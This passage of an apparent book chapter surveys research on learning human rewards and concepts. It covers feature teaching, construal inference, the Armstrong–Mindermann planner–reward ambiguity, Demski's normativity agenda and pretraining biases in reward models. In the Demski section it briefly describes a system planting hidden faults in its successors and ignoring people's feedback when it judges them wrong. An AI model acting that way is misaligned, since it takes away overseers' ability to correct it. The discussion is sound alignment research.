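Teaching features takes work, but other people may be able to use them later. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, applied this idea in PRESCA, a system that keeps a vocabulary of concepts it shares with its users. They tested it in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where an agent has to deliver a ladder, either by making one from a plank or by repairing a broken one from a storage area. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the vocabulary doesn't yet include "in the storage area".

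The user names the new concept, "storage area", and connects it to one the system already has by specifying that an agent can pick up the broken ladder only there. The system lets the agent wander until it picks up the broken ladder, which gives a likely example of the new concept. The system also collects nearby situations, and the user labels whether the concept is present in each. The system trains a classifier on these labels, and the agent then receives a large penalty whenever the classifier classifies its situation as being in the storage area.

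This took 303 yes-or-no answers from a program playing the user. When the connection ran through one further concept that the system also had to learn, it took 381 answers, and the program also had to mark the relevant part of 15 images. With two further concepts, it took 382 answers and 30 marked images. A version without the marked images needed 527 and 689 answers in these two cases. All these agents delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area on all ten maps, whereas an agent trained without the preference always went in. The experiment measures savings against another way of teaching the same concept, so it doesn't show how many comparisons of whole behaviours would have been enough.

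*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2023) compares its method with learning from comparisons. Its attributes vary by degree, such as a walking robot's step size or how sharply a car steers when it changes lanes. Developers first rank about 200 clips by each attribute. The system learns from these rankings to score the attributes, then learns a reward that can aim for any combination of scores. A user watches the robot and asks for more or less of an attribute, such as softness of movement, until satisfied.

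The researchers set 20 target behaviours in each of four simulated domains, with nine attributes in all. The table gives the results for the more successful of their two methods. The averages cover only successful attempts.

| Domain | Successes with attributes | Average pieces of feedback | Successes with comparisons | Average number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
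| Robot arm lifting objects | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | not reported |
| Walking robot | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

The user's share of the work fell by a factor of 20 or more, but the developers also had to order 200 clips. If putting one clip in order takes about as much effort as answering one comparison, the method takes less total effort than plain comparisons only once the walking robot has at least three users.

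The test also favours attributes. An attempt succeeded if the behaviour came close to the target's attribute strengths, so every simulated user wanted something the attributes could describe, whereas real users might not. Even so, learning from comparisons alone reached the target every time in two of the domains.

### Asking which features mattered

People can also name the relevant features while they compare. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game about foraging for mushrooms. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. A person chooses the better of two mushrooms, and can also say which has the better smell, which has the better colour, and so on. They can then explain which features decided their choice.

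The learner treats any feature the person didn't mention as having made no difference. It can then swap any of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keep the verdict. If a person mentions only smell and the mushrooms differ in all six features, the learner can swap the other five in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, so one answer yields 31 extra comparisons.

This would resolve the original ambiguity in the painkiller answers. If a rater says "because it's correct" and doesn't mention length, politeness or the source, swapping those three features between the answers gives seven new comparisons. In one of them, a curt, unsourced answer with the right limit beats a long, courteous, sourced answer with the wrong one. Only one of the 15 readings fits all the comparisons. But if the rater also cared about the source and didn't mention it, the learner would learn from the extra comparisons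 to ignore sources. Peng and colleagues add that such swaps are easy with mushrooms but may be hard with text, because nobody can simply exchange the toxicity of two answers.

In simulations, the full method needed fewer pairs of mushrooms than comparisons alone to learn an accurate reward. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. But counting pairs overstates the saving, because a person who compares two mushrooms and then each of their six features gives seven answers instead of one.

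A study with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, supports the simulations and gives some idea of the effort involved. People who judged every feature separately took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. People who chose and also described what mattered did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, although a real difference could easily go undetected with groups of 12. The researchers had taught all the participants a scoring rule, so the study shows that people can report the features in a rule they have just learned, which is easier than working out what they value.

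### What people leave out

Someone has to think of a feature before a robot can learn it separately. Tien and colleagues had a network learn the reward for the Feeding task without information about the food. The resulting robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had that information. A robot trained on the real reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. A list of features that omits the food would presumably fail in the same way. *Asking Smarter Questions* finds features that earlier teaching left unsettled, but it still assumes a set of candidates to search. A language model can propose them from a description of the task, which makes an omission less likely but can't rule it out.

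A robot may be able to notice that a feature is missing when no weights on its existing features fit what the person does. It can then lower its confidence and ask for help. Bobu and Peng explain that this is unreliable because an inexperienced person's mistakes can look just like the effect of a missing feature, and a badly learned feature causes similar trouble. The worst case is when the existing features fit the person's behaviour but explain it wrongly. Suppose someone pushes a robot's arm away from a vase next to a laptop, and the robot has a feature for the laptop but none for the vase. It will conclude that the person cares a lot about the laptop, and nothing will seem to be missing until someone moves the vase.

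Separate teaching doesn't remove spurious features either. Bobu and Peng point out that a general-purpose list will contain features irrelevant to the task, some of which will correlate with the relevant ones. The robot can then give weight to the wrong feature even though a person taught it every feature on the list.

Some preferences can't be put into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. In other cases the features exist but people can't name them. Most people can recognise a natural walk, but few could list what makes it natural. Soni and colleagues accept that comparisons suit this kind of tacit knowledge, but want named concepts for preferences that are easy to state, such as staying out of a storage area. Guan and colleagues combine the two. Their system learns from clips how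 a robot can walk, and the user adjusts only properties that have names, such as step length. Separate teaching therefore can't fully replace comparisons, and for tacit preferences, requiring categories first would exclude the people best able to judge.

### The two approaches on the same number of questions

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) gave both approaches the same number of questions for learning a representation. Their simulated robot arm carries a cup, a block or a utensil near things such as a stove and a laptop. How much a feature matters depends on the context. For example, distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. When features are taught separately, the user compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a single named feature. If the stove is off in both, the user calls them equal, however close the robot is.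 The other learner gets no such questions and must learn these effects from general preferences across up to 50 training tasks.

In the experiment where context affected only one feature, the researchers gave each learner 100 questions to learn its representation, then tested how many ordinary preferences it needed to learn new rewards. Across their simulations, separate teaching reached the same accuracy as the rival method with a tenth as many preferences, and was up to 15% better after five to ten. But the researchers gave the separately taught learner the basic features, such as distance from the stove, and assumed that the user could identify the one that depended on context. The 100 questions don't include the work of supplying those features. Since the rival method reached the same accuracy with more preferences, the results suggest that separate teaching reduced the number of preferences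 needed but wasn't necessary.

People can also supply a category when they give a judgement. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison. They describe a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training pair the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a learner could attribute the person's choice to colour. The learner can tell from the reason "because it picks up the large box" that size decided the choice.

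A language model turns the reason into a direction, ψ, in the space where the learner represents clips. The learner then splits its representation of each clip, φ, into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_along

If φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), the part along the reason is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). Training makes the part along the reason account for the person's choice. In one version, it also pushes the remainders of the two clips towards equal scores, so a difference in colour should not affect the reward. The researchers tested this by swapping the colours. In a separate set of tasks, they tested the learned reward on a task it had not been trained on. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when conditions changed, and up to twice the success on new tasks.

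This learner has no prepared list of features, and the person names a category only when giving feedback that depends on it. That counts against the strong requirement. A defender of the requirement could reply that the language model had already learned from text what "large" means before anyone compared two boxes.

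## Inferring a person's categories and values together

A learner can estimate both a person's categories and their values from the same behaviour, as in the bike-lane case, instead of being given its features beforehand or forming them from comparisons.

### Planning with a simplified picture

Rane and colleagues build on a theory of planning that one of them, Mark Ho, helped to develop. People usually plan with a simplified picture of a situation, called a construal, because considering every detail takes more effort. A construal can lead to a bad plan if it leaves out something important, such as the difference between the bike lane and the pavement.

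The usual way to estimate a person's values from their actions is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour, usually a demonstration, and looks for a reward that would explain it. An observer who has watched a trajectory ζ uses Bayes's rule to decide how probable each reward R is:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

P(R) is how probable the observer thought R was beforehand. P(ζ | R) is how probable the actions would be if the person had that reward, and it comes from multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions:

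P(ζ | R) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ; R, T)

Here π is the chance that someone who plans well, but not perfectly, takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. T describes what each action really leads to, so the formula assumes that the person knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues replace T with the person's construal, T̃, and infer it along with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

### Alice's coffee

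In their example, Alice wants coffee and can choose between a family bakery and a fast-food place. She strongly prefers the bakery and will walk any distance to it if she thinks she can get in. But the bakery is in an enclosed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes she likes fast food better.

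A made-up example shows how joint inference avoids this mistake. Suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, in another part of town, the bakery and the fast-food place are both in plain view, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard and she goes for fast food. If she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite 95% of the time. If she thinks she can reach only one, she always goes to that one.

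| What Alice prefers and knows | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|
| Bakery; knows about the unlocked buildings | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery; doesn't know | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.950 |
| Fast food; knows | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food; doesn't know | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.050 |

The standard observer considers only the two rows in which Alice knows about the buildings. If both preferences seemed equally likely at first, this observer is now 95% sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely is 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

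Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much the wrong assumption can cost. Suppose one system learns how to act with the person's construal taken into account, and another learns without it. When both act in the real world, the difference in the reward they can expect is at most

(γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²) · max ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁

R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and γ is the discount, which is close to 1 if the distant future matters. The last term is the sum of the differences between the real probabilities of an action's outcomes and those in the construal, for the action where this sum is largest. Rane and colleagues describe the limit as tight and conclude that the risk grows quickly when rewards are large, the future matters a lot or the construal is far from the truth.

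The limit isn't informative for Alice. She thinks that pushing the door will certainly leave her outside, but it will certainly let her in, so the last term has its highest possible value, 2. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180. But under those conditions anyone's total must be between −10 and 10 points, so the difference can't exceed 20. An upper limit also doesn't show how large the loss usually is.

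### Mazes with shortcuts that some people miss

To see whether the mistake happens in practice, the researchers simulated people walking through three grid worlds to a pink or a yellow goal. Blue three-by-three blocks stood in the way. Most squares in a block were solid, but some blocks had light blue squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. A walker who didn't understand notches treated the whole block as solid. Two preferences and two levels of understanding gave four scenarios, each run in all three grids, for a total of twelve trajectories.

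In the hard scenario, the walker preferred the pink goal but didn't understand notches. It reached the pink goal in only one of the three grids, because the only path to it in the other two went through a notch. The learner that inferred only the reward confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow. The learner that inferred reward and construal together correctly concluded that the walker preferred pink. When the walkers understood notches, the two learners did about equally well.

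The researchers generated the walks from the same two construals that the joint learner was choosing between, so its success is less impressive than it sounds. The result shows that ignoring a construal can reverse the answer, but not that a learner could find a construal it wasn't given.

The researchers then showed replays of the walks to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that they could pass through notches, and whether they preferred pink. In three of the scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preference correctly. In the hard one, 70% did. The researchers compared these answers with the conclusions of the two learners:

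| Learner | Correlation with people's answers about preferences | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Infers reward only | 0.757 | 0.242 |
| Infers reward and construal | 0.970 | 0.029 |

The p-values are what these correlations would give with only four data points, one per scenario, so the joint learner's advantage depends mostly on the single hard scenario. The instructions told participants that notches were hard to see, that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that every walker would go to their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. People can evidently reason about someone's construal when they know what it might leave out. It is unclear whether they would have thought of the notches unprompted, and even with the prompt, 30% misread the hard case.

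### Whether concepts have to come first

In the title of Rane and colleagues' paper, "prerequisite" means something presupposed, not a stage that comes first, as Alice's trips illustrate. Her first trip suggests that she likes the bakery, so ignorance best explains the other two. An observer who ignored her preferences could not work out what she knew, because someone who loves fast food might make those two trips with or without that knowledge.

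The list of possible construals does come first. The designers decided that a walker might see a notch as a passage or as a wall, and the learner only had to choose between them. If the truth isn't on the list, the learner will pick something else. Suppose Alice knows that the building is unlocked but thinks it rude to walk through. She makes the same three trips, and the learner concludes that she doesn't know about the door. The learner still gets her favourite coffee right, but a robot guide that relied on its conclusion about the door would lead her through the building.

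Rane and colleagues accept that a handwritten construal model like theirs would clearly be insufficient outside the laboratory, where there are countless more features. Listing every construal soon becomes unmanageable, because if each one can include or leave out any of 30 details, there are 2³⁰ possible construals, or more than a billion. A program could instead generate construals as needed, starting with the simplest because people prefer construals that take little effort. It would need an inductive bias towards simple construals and a stock of details to build them from, but not a complete list. The strong requirement therefore holds for the maze learner as built, but not for joint inference in general.

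"Concept" is also too strong a word for what these walkers lack. Rane and colleagues apply their argument to a surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient, and to a driver who changes lanes without seeing a car in the blind spot. A medical assistant shouldn't infer that the surgeon meant to do it, and a braking system shouldn't infer that the driver wants a collision. But the surgeon has the category "surgical instrument" and the driver has the category "car". They are missing a fact, so these cases are closer to the viewer who was wrong about the robot's grasp than to someone who divides the world into different categories.

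In a later paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the claim about order more explicitly. They argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. They give the example of young children, who think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child like this and an adult might struggle to agree on a fair way to share juice.

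I don't think the example shows that concepts must be learned before values. A child who gets the short glass and protests is giving the adult feedback. The adult could conclude that the child is greedy, or that the child wants equal shares and judges quantity by height. Swapping the glasses would help the adult tell which, because a greedy child would keep the tall glass without complaint, while a fair-minded one might offer to even things up. The adult would learn the child's concept of quantity and the child's values from the same reactions. *Concept Alignment* itself describes how people keep adjusting their concepts to each other through conversation and joint work, which doesn't sound like something they finish before turning to values.

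### The same behaviour from opposite values

Joint inference worked for Alice because it assumed that she usually goes to the place she likes best. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without such an assumption. They divide a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy π is what they would do in every situation, and a pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

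They assume that an observer already knows the person's whole policy, π, so watching for longer would add nothing. Their first theorem is that every reward R still fits, because some planner produces π from it. For example, a planner could ignore its input and always output π.

The simplest case needs only two planners. Suppose bakery coffee is worth 1 to Alice and fast food 0, and she picks whatever is worth most. She goes to the bakery. Now suppose bakery coffee is worth −1 and fast food 0, and she picks whatever is worth least. She goes to the bakery again. In general, define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

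−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A person who successfully pursues what they want therefore acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always acts against their own wishes. A system that served the second person's wishes would do the worst possible thing for the first.

Hedging between the possible rewards doesn't remove the danger. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that, whatever the system does, some reward that fits the behaviour would give it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

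### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. This would be the obvious way to dismiss the theory that Alice constantly works against herself. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

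Any pair that fits the person can generate their policy, because a program only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

- The person wants nothing (the reward is always 0), and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person gets a point for doing whatever π prescribes in each situation, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
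- The person loses a point for doing whatever π prescribes, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs little more than a description of π and a few lines of code. A realistic account needs to be longer, because it must separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The policy contains only the prices, so a realistic account has to specify how much of each price reflected taste and how much reflected the digits, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

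Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they support this with arguments like the one above. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true account of a person was a single character. They exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, but that term has no settled definition. The result that the true account and its opposite are about equally simple is firmer, because in any ordinary language, reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs.

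Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, which concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can deduce these from behaviour alone, but people must already share some of them, since they routinely judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few such assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest. They think the assumption that people are rational apart from random errors is too strong, because many human errors are systematic, and the assumption that the simplest account is right is too weak on its own.

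Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. RLHF already relies on a normative assumption here. With scores of 2.3 and 1.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gave answer A a 75% chance of being chosen. Suppose we change the sign of every score and also assume that people tend to choose the answer they like less. The formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

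With scores of −2.3 and −1.2, A again has a 75% chance of being chosen. The two versions fit any set of comparisons equally well, so comparisons alone can't show which is right. Developers use the first because they assume, sensibly, that people usually choose what they prefer.

### How this differs from separating categories and values

The theorem doesn't support the strong requirement. Even if the learner had a perfect list of categories, every comparison would still fit both a set of weights and its opposite. The learner needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices, which no list of categories contains.

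Such an assumption wouldn't settle the categories either. Suppose we know that Alice reliably chooses what she likes best, and that she likes the bakery. She could like it for its pastries, its short queue or its owners, and we can't tell which just from knowing that she is rational. Her categories and their weights are both part of her reward, whereas the planner connects that reward with her actions.

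The ambiguity between planner and reward is also the more harmful of the two. Reversing the planner and the reward changes every score and makes the best behaviour the worst, while replacing "accuracy" with "length plus accuracy" left every score unchanged.

Construals belong mainly on the planner's side of this division. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the ways in which people fall short of rationality, so if Alice wrongly thinks the door is locked, she has an ordinary reward and a planner that relies on a false belief. On this view, the maze learner in Rane and colleagues did infer a planner and a reward together. It could do so because it excluded the reversed walker and considered only walkers who pursued their favourite goal, whether or not they understood notches.

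### Leaving the interpretation of feedback open

A developer who writes normative assumptions into a learner may get them wrong. The learner could instead learn them from people, but any method for doing so also needs assumptions. In his series of posts *Pointing at Normativity*, which also includes his reply on the pointers problem, Abram Demski looks for a way to keep all of these assumptions open to revision.

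His model is the way children learn a language. They hear plenty of mistakes, and the rules that adults can state never cover every case. Even the adults' corrections are sometimes wrong. Yet most children come to speak well, and they learn to recognise some of what they heard as mistakes. Demski wants a system that could learn from people's judgements in the same way, and he sets three main requirements:

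- No piece of feedback is beyond doubt. People can give a judgement while admitting that they are unsure, and the system can later change its view of what the judgement meant.
- No scoring rule is final. The system can revise its account of what people value, its method for learning that account, its way of choosing the method, and so on. What it learns at one level must carry over to the others, because people can give feedback on only a few.
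- People can judge how the system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. The system must generalise from these judgements, and no part of it that adapts can be exempt from them.

The first requirement directly concerns categories. When people call something "weird", they often mean that it is unusual, but sometimes that it is bad, and the system should be able to learn which. It should also be able to keep what it learned from a label after it gives up the category behind it. If people have sorted foods into fruit and vegetables, and the system later decides that this distinction isn't useful, their labels still contain information about the foods. For the painkiller answers, a system might first interpret the rater's choice as approval of length, then learn from other judgements that raters use length as a sign of care, and reinterpret the original choice. Feedback could then correct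 the categories the system started with.

It would still need that starting point. Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with two colleagues, objects that learning to infer what people really mean from their feedback only restates the problem, because no feedback about the meaning is fully trustworthy either. A single level that judges itself would end the regress, but its conclusions would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and two such systems might never agree. He adds that the comparison with language is imperfect, since good journalism and good fiction follow different norms and no single usage is correct. He doesn't count the unsolved regress as a failure, because Demski was setting out a research agenda.

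Demski tried to build an example using a quantiliser, which takes a collection of mostly safe options, ranks them by a score and picks at random from the top few per cent. This limits the damage if the score is wrong. In his construction, the options are systems that can propose a score and a safe collection for the next round. The rounds continue until another one would make no difference.

He thought the most significant problem with his first version was that it failed on reinterpretation. The designer had to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the system's beliefs, and that translation was then permanently fixed. The system could get better at interpreting other evidence about values, but not at interpreting its trainers' feedback. He also doubted that people could correct the whole process, because a harmful system in the first round could plant subtle faults in its successors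 and no longer be present in the result.

Demski's second version takes people's feedback literally in the first round and reinterprets it in later rounds. In the ideal case, people can always change the outcome by adding feedback, however freely the later rounds reinterpret it. But a real system would have to start reinterpreting before people had given all their feedback, and he warns that it could start ignoring their feedback on important matters where it was confident they were wrong.

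Each round can also multiply the risk by up to 100. If one option in a million would be catastrophic and the quantiliser picks from the top 1%, the chance of catastrophe could be as high as one in 10,000. If the next round does the same from that result, the chance could be one in 100, and after a third round there is no guarantee against catastrophe. Demski hoped that the system would get better at recognising catastrophes with each round, but he couldn't show that it would improve fast enough, and he came to suspect that quantilisers were the wrong place to start.

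## Categories supplied by pretraining

The designers of Rane and colleagues' maze learner supplied its list of construals, whereas a reward model for text starts as a language model, with whatever pretraining has given it. A language model that can continue a polite letter politely and a rude one rudely must already encode something about the difference.

### From predicting words to giving a score

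A language model turns a text into a representation, usually a list of several thousand numbers. Its last layer turns that list into a probability for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach one that outputs a single score:

r(x) = w · h(x)

Here x is a prompt together with an answer, h(x) is its representation, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h(x). The developers then use the Bradley–Terry formula to train the model on comparisons. This training usually adjusts both w and the layers that produce h(x).

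Suppose two answers about the painkiller differ only in one digit of the dose, and h gives both the same list of numbers. Their scores are then equal for any weights w, so the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, however many comparisons are used to adjust w. Training that also adjusts the earlier layers can solve the problem, because the texts differ and the layers can learn to encode the difference. Developers who freeze those layers to save computing power can't use this solution.

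Two different texts will rarely get the same numbers, but the difference may be too small to be much use. A 75% prediction requires a gap of 1.1 points, so if the texts differ by 0.001 in a single number, that number needs a weight of 1,100. A weight that large would also magnify every irrelevant variation in the same number.

The size of the difference also affects how quickly the model learns. When the training program adjusts only the weights, each comparison changes them by

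η(1 − p)(h(A) − h(B))

where A is the answer the person chose, p is the probability the model gave to that choice, and η is a small step size. In a made-up example, A is more polite than B and more accurate. The number that records politeness differs by 2 between the answers, while the one that records accuracy differs by only 0.2. If the weights start at 0, then p is 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 raises the weight on politeness by 0.1 and the weight on accuracy by 0.01. Politeness now adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the gap between the scores, and accuracy adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

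Politeness therefore gets 100 times as much credit from the same choice. If the developers used pairs that differed only in accuracy, they would need about 100 comparisons to produce the gap that one comparison produces for politeness. A learner needs fewer comparisons for a property that pretraining has made prominent, whether the property is one the developers want or a spurious one such as length.

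### Adjusting what a robot sees

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *What Matters to You?* that pretrained vision can give robots only a small head start until the representation is adjusted using people's preferences. They started with a network pretrained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers, and trained only that layer.

A person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. The training treats the ranking as a claim about similarity, in which the best video, i, is more like the second, j, than like the worst, k:

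P = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

The distance d is found by pairing the frames of one video with those of another so that the total distance between paired frames is as small as possible. With distances of 1 and 3, P is about 0.88. Training adjusts the 32 numbers to make the person's rankings as probable as possible. The robot then earns more reward the closer its frames are to the matching frames in a demonstration the person likes. People's preferences thus help form the robot's sense of which things resemble each other. Quine thought a child must have such a sense before reward could teach it a word.

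In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a simulated arm that should push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A harder version added cubes that the arm should leave alone. A program standing in for the person supplied 150 rankings. The table gives the rank correlation between each learned reward and the real one, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

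| Source of the reward | Two objects | With extra cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation adjusted with preferences | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary RLHF on the same preferences | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet representation, unadjusted | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| R3M (pretrained on first-person video), unadjusted | 0.03 | −0.17 |

The pretrained representations were almost useless until they were adjusted using preferences. They must have encoded the objects in some form, because adjusting one layer was enough to bring them out, but the distances between images mostly reflected other things. Robot arms trained with the adjusted representation succeeded about 70% of the time, while the alternatives rarely exceeded about 10%. The method still reached about 45% with only 25 rankings, whereas ordinary RLHF improved only slightly when the rankings were doubled to 300.

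This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because its reward also used ten expert demonstrations and the ordinary RLHF reward did not. The demonstrations can't explain the whole advantage, since the unadjusted representations used them too and failed. The adjusted representation also transferred to a different make of arm without further rankings, with a correlation of 0.47.

The researchers then used a real robot arm, which had to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges and put a fork gently into a bowl. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day, so they asked a person for 20 rankings and used the learned reward to generate 200 more. They tested each version of the robot in 15 arrangements of each task and recorded how often it behaved as the person wanted.

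| Training | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the initial demonstrations | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Adjusted representation, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With 15 arrangements, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so the ranking of the better methods is uncertain. Adjusting the representation made a much larger difference to the results from 20 rankings. This supports the arithmetic above, since a small amount of feedback achieved more once the relevant property was easy to read, which pretraining alone had not accomplished.

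### Scoring every word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested which answers finished reward models score highly. They gave ten models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, and ranked the results. The search covered about 128,000 tokens for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. These tokens include word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. The ten models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and had between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

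One developer trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "freedom". Across all ten models, the choice of base language model accounted for 27% of the variance in how their rankings differed.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although how common a word is has no obvious connection with whether it names the greatest thing ever. This held for all ten models when the question asked for the best thing. Part of the reason is that pleasant words are common. After the researchers allowed for that, the effect remained clear in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect it carries over from pretraining, which rewards a language model for giving common words a high probability.

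The researchers also compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices made by 12,515 visitors to the website EloEverything. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors would put a random pair of items in the same order about 64% of the time, and two models would do so about 77% of the time. Visitors ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the visitors saw pictures and weren't a representative sample. The models may agree more with one another because of similar preference data or similar pretraining, but we can't tell which from these rankings.

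### Values that come with the language model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) aimed to separate them. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored nouns from two lists that psychologists had compiled, rather than the whole vocabulary. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. For each reward model and question, they took the median rank of each group of words.

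When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the results are normally distributed, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

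This moderate difference extends to the top of the rankings, which matters most when reinforcement learning pushes a system towards high scores. Among the tokens both families share, the ten highest-scoring for the Gemma models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. On a separate list of moral words, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher for positive questions, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The pattern for negative questions was less clear.

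The researchers then looked for the same difference before any reward modelling. They compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns as the next word after the same questions. The difference appeared in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions that had only been pretrained.

A second test uses the mathematics of RLHF. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how strongly the reward counts, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The same formula gives the reward that would turn one language model into another. If the first model gives a token probability p and the second gives it q, the token's reward is log q − log p, up to an added constant and a scale factor.

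The raw difference is erratic for tokens that neither model would ever produce. If p is one in a trillion and q one in a billion, the difference is 6.9, far more than the 1.6 for a token that rises from 10% to 50%. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The rare token now gets about 0.000000003 and the common one 0.48. In a check on a copy of Gemma trained to answer with ten words about authority, the measure recovered those words.

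With the real models, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap was generally larger for larger models.

### How much feedback it takes to remove the difference

Published reward models differ in many ways besides the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and comparisons for both. They used about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from another. The results depended on the amount of data but little on its source.

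In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma model had raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model had raised its scores for communion words such as "families", but their scores still differed. Across the runs, it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two models close together.

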